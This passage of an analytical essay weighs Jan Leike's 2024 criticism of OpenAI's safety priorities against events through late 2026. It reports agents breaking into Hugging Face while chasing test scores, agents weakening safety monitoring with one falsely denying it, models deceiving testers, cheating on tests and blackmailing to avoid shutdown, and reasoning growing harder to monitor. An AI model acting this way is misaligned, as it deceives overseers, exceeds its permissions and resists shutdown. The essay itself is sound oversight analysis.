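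The account the three gave of the period before their dismissal does not fit a steady decline. Until the week they lost their jobs, they said, employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They called this part of what made the company special. The praise deserves some weight because people who have just lost their jobs rarely praise their employer's culture. However, it also helped their case, since a more open culture would make their own conduct look more normal.

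Other evidence from 2026 points the same way. 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which popularized the term "pacing" that the letter credits Wang with coining. In June 2024 only four current employees had signed the right-to-warn letter. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than signing with three, and the two texts asked for different things, but 394 signatures would be surprising if staff had steadily become more afraid to speak.

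OpenAI also recruited experienced safety researchers after many others had left. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These hires and the end of the exit agreements suggest that some things improved after Leike's thread.

The three are much weaker witnesses to the years Leike described. They wrote that openness had been a feature of OpenAI "since its inception". But Wang was only an intern there in 2019 and did not return until 2025, and the other two worked elsewhere when Leike resigned.

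## Whether OpenAI was getting ready for more capable AI

Leike's third charge was a forecast, and by late 2026 outsiders could begin to check it. OpenAI had released several generations of more capable models and was running large numbers of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. But Leike had not said when the company needed to be ready, or how ready it had to be. The best available standard is the list of eight areas in his thread. He named the areas without defining them, so the requirements in this table are an interpretation.

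| Area | What being ready would require | What OpenAI had in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Nobody can steal a model, and a model under test cannot get out | A security team, though Aschenbrenner had warned directors that security was weak |
| Monitoring | Somebody quickly notices when a model misbehaves, including inside the company | Checks for abuse of ChatGPT by its users |
| Preparedness | Staff measure dangerous abilities early and have safeguards ready before a model acquires them | The Preparedness Framework, five months old, and a team to apply it |
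| Safety | Products do not harm their users or anyone else | Reviews before release, with some outside testing |
| Adversarial robustness | Safeguards hold when people try hard to break them | Continuing repairs to ChatGPT's safeguards |
| Alignment | Models keep to their developers' intentions even when nobody is checking | RLHF, and early results from the Superalignment team |
| Confidentiality | Research secrets and users' data stay private | Rules against leaks, which it cited when it dismissed Aschenbrenner |
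| Societal impact | Somebody works out the effects on jobs and institutions in time to act | Policy researchers, including Miles Brundage |

OpenAI had made some preparations by May 2024. Since GPT-4, for example, it has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. But most of these preparations were designed for a chatbot that answers one person at a time. The evidence since then is mainly about security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment, with much less on adversarial robustness and confidentiality.

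### What happened to the later safety teams

Five months after it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a group that advised the company on whether it and the world could handle AGI. Brundage, the group's senior adviser, resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", meaning ready to develop, deploy and govern more capable systems safely.

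This supports Leike's claim less than it seems to. AGI did not exist in October 2024, so OpenAI could have been unready then and still on course to be ready in time. Brundage also thought every leading AI company was unready, whereas Leike was criticising only OpenAI. Still, closing the team that studied readiness seems unlikely to have helped OpenAI prepare.

OpenAI gave the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company. Piedmont Exedra reports that Rosie Campbell, one of those who left, saw no opening where she could focus on the work she wanted to do.

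Altman had announced another group, Mission Alignment, in September 2024, led by the researcher Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. He left the company that July.

In the same month, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. Heidecke's work had included alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities.

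In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which a spokesperson denied. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had described a similar arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams took over each subject, so the two sides disagree mostly about whether this still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team for about five months, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

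TNW objected that no single team now had a complete view, which may be too strong, since Jain presumably has one. It would be more useful to know whether the people who rate a model's dangers are separate from those who build it. OpenAI did not address this in its denial.

### Safety specialists inside research teams

There is a reasonable case for what OpenAI did. According to CTech, Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". A central safety team's warnings can go unheeded because its members assess models that other people build. A specialist who works beside the engineers sees problems sooner and can fix some of them immediately. Many security departments have spread out their staff for this reason.

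But specialists lose some independence this way. OpenAI needs its research managers to produce better models quickly, so a safety specialist who reports to one of them may have to ask for a delay from the person it would hurt most. A company can reduce this problem by keeping a separate group with the power to say no.

At OpenAI that group is the Safety and Security Committee, which has four members, according to Fortune (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that all four are part-time board members and that there is no public evidence they have dedicated staff. Even so, the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, testified that its requests for more data had held up other models, in addition to the two delays it formally requested. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee heard about the company's agents before the summer of 2026.

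Kolter's testimony to the jury in Musk's lawsuit, reported in The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), is also the best public account of what OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff did. Some built guardrails and ran evaluations, while others applied the Preparedness Framework, worked on alignment, wrote the document that sets out how models should behave, or carried out investigations. He said other teams were doing some of the research that the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams had done.

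If so, a list of dissolved teams makes OpenAI's loss look larger than it was. Leike said in 2023 that probably more than a hundred people were aligning current models, so the total does not appear to have shrunk, although OpenAI was a much bigger company by 2026. But Kolter's total includes both people who stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers and people who study how to control systems smarter than humans. Leike was mainly worried about controlling those smarter systems, and there is no figure for how many people work on that. Kolter said only that "some" of the old research continued.

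### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's worst known failure came in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Instead, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems.

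Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. That is less sinister than a plan to harm Hugging Face, but it is still a failure of alignment, because the agents pursued a high score in ways their developers would never have allowed.

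What OpenAI's staff did in the weeks before the attack says more about readiness:

- In May a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand how important this was.
- On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and restarted cybersecurity tests three days later.
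- After the attack, it took OpenAI a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and reported it to law enforcement.

OpenAI also had a tool, chain-of-thought monitoring, that might have caught the problem. This software checks the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Running them would have required compute and engineering time, but no scientific discovery.

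Not For Private Gain concluded that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, though this is easier to say afterwards. Staff at a company that runs thousands of agents must see many strange things, and outsiders do not know how many earlier alerts turned out to be harmless. Even so, OpenAI had several warnings in two months, all involving the same sort of behaviour. An employee told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and the US senator Richard Blumenthal quoted the remark in a letter to Altman.

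In the letter, Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the damage was wider than OpenAI had admitted. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and suggested that the company had known by June. Blumenthal also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had given the outside investigators data from only one week. The investigators had written that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Both statements can be true, because the investigators were describing limits on what they could publish, not on the data they could see.

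More cases came out in the autumn. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. A few days later ABC News reported two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a benign kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

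Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many agents OpenAI runs. The count also makes OpenAI look worse than a company that keeps its cases secret. The two monitoring cases are troubling despite their small number, because OpenAI had already promised better monitoring after the July break-in.

### The August slowdown

The best evidence that OpenAI was preparing for more capable AI is its decision to slow work on Astra in August 2026. It paused some training and testing, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 3 September it began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

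A pause of a few weeks may have been long enough. OpenAI said it was adding isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and more monitoring. A company can install measures like these quickly if it already knows how they work. Nobody has published evidence showing whether OpenAI's measures were sufficient.

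The state of the Preparedness Framework is harder to defend. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025 and had not written any safeguards for models at the critical level. It planned to add them before a model reached that level, but Astra reached it first, and on 18 August OpenAI announced that it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising measures it should have decided on beforehand. Improvised safeguards can work, and detailed ones are difficult to write before a model exists. But OpenAI set this deadline for itself and missed it, which makes the deadline one of the clearest available tests of its preparedness.

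The rules also became less binding in one respect. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California safety law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a narrower and weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For instance, it applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models that the company uses internally. The California law penalises OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, which leaves out much of what went wrong with the July agents because they were running inside the company.

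### Outside assessors inside the company

Launch tests could not have prevented the July break-in either, because it happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. Apollo wanted the role for itself, but the argument holds, because an evaluator who receives a nearly finished model cannot see what earlier versions did or whether anyone was watching them.

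On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would start with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, including how well they detect deception.

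Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. In July, for example, it was employees who had noticed something odd weeks earlier.

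OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. It also agreed to let Apollo publish the limits on its access, so readers will at least know what Apollo could not check. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had created the programme without being forced to, but thought it fell short of the September pledge.

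The programme may eventually provide much better evidence about Leike's charge. Apollo's pilot should run until about March 2027. For now, the programme shows that OpenAI is more willing to be examined than it was in 2024.

### Pachocki's essay

On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's release began, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever in May 2024. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly.

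Pachocki's argument depends on how models generalise, meaning how they behave in situations unlike those in their training. One of the two main ways he described to align a model is to reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but can fail in situations training did not cover. He wrote that in the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

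Developers can also build on the examples of good conduct in the text a model learns from, but further training on very hard goals can undo the effect. The model may learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Since nobody has a good theory of generalisation, OpenAI has to check what its models actually do, and its main method has been chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

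- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to hide the rest.
- Models are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.
- Models can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning at all.

He hoped research could reverse some of this, partly by training monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. He also thought Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had called Astra "less monitorable" at launch, so it was asking people to trust that the model behaved better even though its behaviour had become harder to check.

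Pachocki wanted companies to slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety standards, and governments to make such standards mandatory. He also argued that companies needed smarter models to defend against dangerous ones. Kahn called this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. A company could do both if it trained defensive models only as fast as it could check them, but Pachocki did not say how anyone would decide when it had reached that limit.

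### Whether the essay bears out Leike's warning

The essay strongly supports Leike in one way. In May 2024 he doubted that OpenAI was on course to solve these problems, and 28 months later its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that it had not solved alignment or monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for long. Both subjects were on Leike's list. Pachocki's admission carries more weight than a critic's opinion would because he had an obvious interest in reassuring customers and investors.

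OpenAI had also returned to the Superalignment team's central idea. Pachocki's first priority was to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, much as Leike and Sutskever had proposed in 2023, when they gave themselves until July 2027 to solve alignment. Kahn reports that OpenAI now aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028 and admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI.

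The essay is weaker evidence that OpenAI's priorities were to blame, because Pachocki wrote about every lab, as Brundage had two years earlier. Models from Meta and from Anthropic, where Leike went, have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. At the time of a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk of losing control of AI was, as Gioino reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026). If companies with different leaders and cultures have the same problem, at least part of it is probably scientific.

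Researchers disagree about how serious the alignment problem is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes one researcher who quit his safety job because he thought existing alignment methods would be enough, and another who cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

Pachocki also gave a reason to doubt that more chips for a separate safety team would have helped much. He wrote that progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been intertwined with broader progress in AI. His examples were RLHF, which was essential to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only with reasoning models. However many chips it had, a safety team would not have found chain-of-thought monitoring without access to a model that reasons in words.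 But Pachocki runs the research that this argument favours, and he chose both examples.

A more direct way to test the argument is to ask what would have prevented each failure of 2026:

| Failure | What would have helped | Whether more compute for the Superalignment team would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got out of their test environment | Better isolation and network security | Probably not |
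| Monitors did not run on the tests | Using a tool that OpenAI already had | Probably not |
| Staff saw warning signs but the tests continued | Clear rules about when to stop | No |
| The framework had no safeguards for critical models | Writing them sooner | No |
| Agents pursued a score in ways nobody intended | Alignment that holds up in new situations | Possibly, since this was the team's subject |
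| Written reasoning became a less reliable guide | New ways to monitor models | Possibly, since the team planned to search for causes of bad behaviour inside models |

So more compute for one team would probably not have prevented most of these failures, which is a good reason to doubt that the 20% pledge would have made OpenAI ready. This does not rebut Leike's third charge, because he wanted the company to give much more of its attention to all eight areas. Four of the six failures in the table were in security, monitoring and preparedness, and better-resourced or more cautious teams could have avoided them with existing methods.

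The problem every lab shares also explains only part of what happened. Like its competitors, OpenAI lacked a theory of generalisation, but it made its own decisions to restart the tests in July and release Astra in September. The release is more revealing because, according to Blumenthal, safety researchers warned that technical changes in Astra could make abuse harder to detect. Some of those researchers had investigated the break-in. Pachocki's three causes are all trends that would affect any company building more capable models, and he did not mention a design choice by OpenAI. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's own choices made part of its monitoring problem worse. Testing how well Astra can be monitored with and without those changes would show by how much.

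## Other explanations of the dispute

Leike argued that OpenAI's leaders had let products displace safety. People inside and outside the company have proposed several other possible causes for the shortage of chips, the end of the Superalignment team and his bitter resignation. If some of these explanations were right, OpenAI would have acted differently before and after May 2024 than if Leike's were, so the record can help to choose between them.

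### A disagreement about method

Altman and Brockman answered Leike's thread on 18 May 2024, in a post that the web forum Devtalk copied under the title *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They pointed to the safety work on GPT-4 and said OpenAI had kept improving the model's behaviour with lessons from its use. They expected future systems to act on people's behalf and thought making them safe would take a lot of foundational work. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, and that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing because nobody can imagine every scenario in advance.

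The reply is an argument about how to make AI safe, and it suggests that OpenAI's leaders cared about safety as much as Leike did but wanted to achieve it in a different way. It does not mention compute, the 20% pledge or the dissolved team.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) explains more of the reasoning. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, the only way to practise is to treat today's models with far more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it expected a series of gradually more useful systems, in which developers learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) had described the same belief just after Leike's thread, reporting that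 OpenAI had decided that releasing the technology widely would expose its flaws quickly. If that is right, a product launch is partly a safety experiment, and Leike was wrong to treat products and safety as competing priorities.

But learning from use only works for faults that people can notice and then repair. Leike was worried about systems smarter than people, whose first serious failure might be hard to notice or impossible to undo. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, criticized the 2025 statement for a related reason. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its history and thought the statement favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible proof of immediate danger. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so it had been cautious and had learned from use at the same time.

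The policy writer Dean Ball made the fullest case for OpenAI's reorganisation a few days after the thread, in *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*. He argued that a separate safety team tends to become an internal police force, which engineers resent and managers learn to discount. For example, he wrote, safety staff had raised the faults that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but others ignored the warnings, partly because they saw safety as a box to tick. He pointed out that OpenAI had no "Supercapabilities" team because making AI smarter was the whole company's job, and he thought safety should be too.

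A reader replied that Superalignment was a research project, never a watchdog, and that OpenAI had a separate trust and safety team closer to Ball's description. Ball had partly conceded this in the article. His shuttle examples also support Leike's claim, since the safety staff were right and their managers did not listen. In 2003, the board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended that NASA give its safety organisation more independence and its own funding, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI did.

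Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research may have been a problem from the start, for much the same reason Ball gave. Holmes thought the reorganisation might be a good idea but said critics had grounds for doubt. The new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. He also sat on the new safety committee with three other directors, and the four made up half of the company's board.

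At least one safety researcher at OpenAI disagreed with Leike's plan on its merits. Boaz Barak, a member of the company's alignment team, argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that safety would not solve itself as AI improved, and that an "AI scientist" would not solve it either. Leike's programme depended on building something like that scientist. Barak was giving a personal opinion. OpenAI's leaders evidently did not share it for long, since Pachocki made an automated researcher the first priority in a 2026 essay.

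Leike's team also ran experiments, so the dispute was not simply about theory versus experiment. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it said researchers could study many of the problems empirically with existing models, and the team's best-known paper did so. The two sides differed more about the purpose of the experiments. Altman and Brockman wanted to find faults in the models OpenAI was about to release, while Leike wanted methods that would still work on models nobody had built. In their reply, however, Altman and Brockman did promise research on "different timescales" and named scalable oversight, one of Leike's own subjects, as a hard problem OpenAI had to solve.

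Altman gave this explanation some support in 2026, when he told the New Yorker that his outlook did not fit a lot of the "traditional A.I.-safety stuff". The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* used the remark to explain why so many safety researchers had left. The remark fits Leike's account just as well, because a chief executive who does not share a field's concerns may fund it differently or fund it less.

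If OpenAI's leaders were moving effort from long-range research to testing, then testing should have gained what the Superalignment team lost. OpenAI does seem to learn from its failures. In July 2026, it described pausing internal use of a new model after several incidents and building new tests from them. But it allowed little time for testing before it launched GPT-4o, and little again for its 2025 models. A company that relied mainly on testing for safety would probably protect the time for it. A disagreement over method probably explains some of the trouble between Leike and the leadership, but it does not explain the hurried tests. Most of the areas on Leike's list, such as security and monitoring, were also practical work of the kind the reply favoured.

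### Lost influence after the November 2023 crisis

The Superalignment team may have lacked compute because Sutskever, its most powerful member, had voted to dismiss Altman. Some reports said Sutskever kept leading the team remotely after Altman's return, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. Without him, they said, the team had nobody with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

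This explanation doesn't require OpenAI to have decided to put products first, or Altman to have taken revenge. Even if everyone behaved fairly, Sutskever, a co-founder who could go straight to Altman, would do better than Leike in a contest for scarce chips. There is no public evidence that Altman punished the team for what Sutskever had done.

Leike's account suggests a longer decline, affecting more than one team, than lost influence alone would explain. If lost influence were the only cause, the team should have had enough compute until November 2023 and too little afterwards, while other safety teams carried on as before. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began, but even the majority said only that access worsened after the crisis, so the crisis probably aggravated an existing problem.

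Other evidence also points to an earlier start. Microsoft's test in India and the false report to the directors about GPT-4's approvals both date from late 2022, when Sutskever was at the height of his influence. Leike also appears to have sent his complaint to board members between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the crisis.

Axios wrote that the May 2024 departures were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of speed as a sign of a wider split. If the dispute had come from one defeated faction, complaints should have faded after it left. But David Robinson, who stayed for more than two years after Leike and Sutskever left, made much the same complaint in October 2026.

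Another problem with citing lost influence in OpenAI's defence is that this explanation is close to Leike's own complaint. If the team could get the promised compute only while a co-founder was arguing for it, the executives who allocated the chips gave little weight to the promise itself.

### Products pay for the compute

OpenAI has long argued that it cannot pursue its mission without a lot of money. When it announced a restructuring plan in December 2024, it wrote that it "once again" needed more capital than it had imagined (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024). One can extend the argument to safety research. To learn how to align the most capable models, researchers need access to those models and many chips. Investors and customers supply most of the money for both because OpenAI sells products. A charity with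 no products could hardly have offered researchers a fifth of a world-class computing fleet, though it could have published papers on alignment.

The amounts give this explanation some weight. OpenAI's compute grew so fast that 2% of it in 2025 was about as much as 20% in 2023. So after a few years, a company that puts products first might give safety researchers a smaller share of its compute but more chips than a slower, more careful company could. If this happened at OpenAI, spending on alignment should have risen in absolute terms as revenue grew, but only OpenAI's own figures could show whether it did.

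OpenAI's lawyers used a version of this argument against Musk. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Randall Jackson, cross-examining the law professor David Schizer, said the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion. He then asked whether OpenAI had to give up any part of its mission for lack of money. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if its board had done its job.

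Jackson's question somewhat weakens OpenAI's defence on compute. If the company has enough money for every part of its mission, a lack of money cannot explain why alignment research should get too little compute. But OpenAI had much less money in early 2024, and even with the money it could not have bought many more chips immediately, because it was already short of capacity for ChatGPT.

Campbell's view that the mission did not necessarily need so much computing power may be right for some safety work, such as policy research or designing better tests. It is hard to apply to the Superalignment team, whose method depended on computing power.

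The need for revenue is a good reason for OpenAI to sell products, and Leike has never said that it should not. He went to work for Anthropic, which also sells AI models and had just secured $4 billion from Amazon. But needing revenue is not a good reason to break a specific promise. OpenAI already knew in July 2023 that it was short of chips, and it could have promised 5%, or 20% with most of it in the final year. If it later found that it had promised too much, it could have said so and published a new figure. Instead, it told the senators that it was keeping the commitment.

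The need for revenue is also a weak excuse for a rushed review. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for another two weeks, it might have lost some sales and a day of headlines before Google's conference, but it would hardly have lost the ability to pay for research.

### Whether the team was worried too early

In May 2024 many people thought the Superalignment team was preparing for a danger that was far away or did not exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* gives a possible explanation of the break based on this view, in which OpenAI's managers realise they have overestimated the risk from very advanced AI and cut the research accordingly, and the researchers feel misunderstood and leave. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that people who gather around an imagined "Great Evil" push each other to more and more extreme beliefs, until they become toxic to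 their organisation and it marginalises them.

LeCun was describing how such groups generally behave and offered no inside knowledge of OpenAI. If the company's managers privately thought the risk was remote, they were saying something else in public at the time. Schulman, Leike's successor, thought AGI was possible within two or three years and suggested that developers might need to slow down if it came sooner than expected. Altman and Brockman also took the coming dangers seriously in their reply.

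The argument was stronger in 2024, when a sceptic could fairly ask for one example of a real model behaving as the team feared. Leike gave several in a January 2026 blog post, *Alignment is not solved*. OpenAI's o1 had deceived its testers at high rates, and o3, in Leike's words, "lies a lot". In tests, most leading models of early 2025 were willing to blackmail people who were about to shut them down. Six months after the post, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The automated researcher that sounded far-fetched in 2023 is also much closer. Leike wrote that Anthropic's models were already writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and doing most of its reading of other models' transcripts.

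So the team's worry had some basis, and it was not decades early. A milder version of the argument has held up better. Perhaps the danger was real, but ordinary alignment work on current models was enough to control it for the time being, and OpenAI lost little by closing a team devoted to a harder problem.

Some of Leike's own evidence supports this. Anthropic tests alignment by having one AI agent try to lure a model into misbehaving and a second AI judge the result. On that test, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved a lot during 2025. Leike concluded that simple measures, such as extra training examples, are very effective. He also reported that Anthropic's research on supervising AI in tasks with no clear right answer had made little progress, although his team had worked on it for much of the year. If a team no longer under OpenAI's constraints could not solve that problem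 in 2025, more chips for Superalignment in early 2024 might not have solved it either.

But Leike did not conclude that the harder research could wait. He wrote that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what the models produced. Many of the simple measures depend on this, and he expected them to stop working as they had once models did things people could not follow. By September 2026 Pachocki was warning that OpenAI's ability to monitor its models through their written reasoning was already shrinking. The Superalignment team had given itself until July 2027 to find methods for such systems, a deadline that looked early in 2023 but now looks about right.

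### Leike's move to Anthropic

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after the thread, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". Quartz noted that he would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, the same subjects he had worked on at OpenAI. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

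A suspicious reader could conclude that Leike wrote the thread partly to benefit himself and Anthropic. Companies rarely hire a senior researcher in eleven days, so he may well have been talking to Anthropic when he wrote it. The thread hurt a competitor of his next employer and made him better known as someone who would give up a powerful job for safety. It may also have helped Anthropic recruit, since Fortune (2024) reported that distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be drawing AI researchers to rivals such as Anthropic. Altman and Brockman did not make this argument in their reply. They thanked Leike for his work and said they expected him to keep contributing to the mission from outside.

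If Leike complained out of self-interest, his complaints should have begun around the time he started looking for another job. His private message to the board is the best evidence that they began much earlier. Five colleagues then confirmed what he said about compute, at some risk to themselves. Leike also posted the thread six days before OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' vested equity, so he may have risked a large sum, though a new employer could have made up some of the loss.

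Schulman had much the same incentives when he left OpenAI for Anthropic that August, yet he praised OpenAI's support for alignment research (Fortune, 2025). Moving to Anthropic evidently did not require criticising OpenAI. Leike's move is also what one would expect if he meant what he wrote in the thread, since a researcher who thinks one company neglects safety will look for another that takes it more seriously.

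Leike's later statements are mixed evidence of self-interest. In December 2024 he criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure because its nonprofit would focus on charity in areas such as health and education instead of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI," he wrote. Anthropic, his employer, stood to gain if the restructuring failed, so this criticism is consistent with both self-interest and principle. But he also suggested that the nonprofit pay for AI governance, safety research and help for people whose jobs AI affects, which would not have particularly benefited Anthropic.

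The January 2026 post is harder to explain by self-interest. In it, Leike rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equal in alignment to Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. He also wrote that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 had cheated on programming tests and that early versions of Opus 4 had deceived testers at record rates. An Anthropic employee who mainly wanted to damage OpenAI would have had no reason to publish any of this.

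The rating is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the thread, that OpenAI would fall far behind its rivals on alignment without the Superalignment team, because OpenAI had kept up by the best measure Leike had. It does not show that Leike had changed his mind about OpenAI's culture. He was comparing models, and a company with hurried reviews can still train a well-behaved model. He also warned that he could not say how much the other companies' models had behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

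### Explanations that fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible, and several describe different steps in the same process. ChatGPT's success made chips scarce and gave executives a strong reason to use them to serve customers. Some executives doubted that a separate long-range programme was the best way to make AI safe, so they had less reason to protect it. Then the programme's one powerful advocate fell from favour. To the team, this would have looked like products displacing safety, and for that team the description would have been accurate, even if no executive ever decided that safety mattered less.

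OpenAI's need for revenue is largely compatible with Leike's account. It explains why products would get chips ahead of safety work, which Leike did not try to explain. Self-interest could have affected when he spoke and how sharply without making anything he said untrue.

Two of the explanations conflict with Leike's when stated in full. Lost influence cannot be the whole cause if safety was already losing priority in 2022 and early 2023, as the evidence suggests. The disagreement over method is the more serious challenge, because Leike's second charge would fail if OpenAI had given safety as much money, time and authority as before and had only used them differently. Yearly totals for all of OpenAI's safety work since 2021, compared with the company's growth, would show whether it had. The closest public substitute is the shrinking time for tests, which favours Leike's account.
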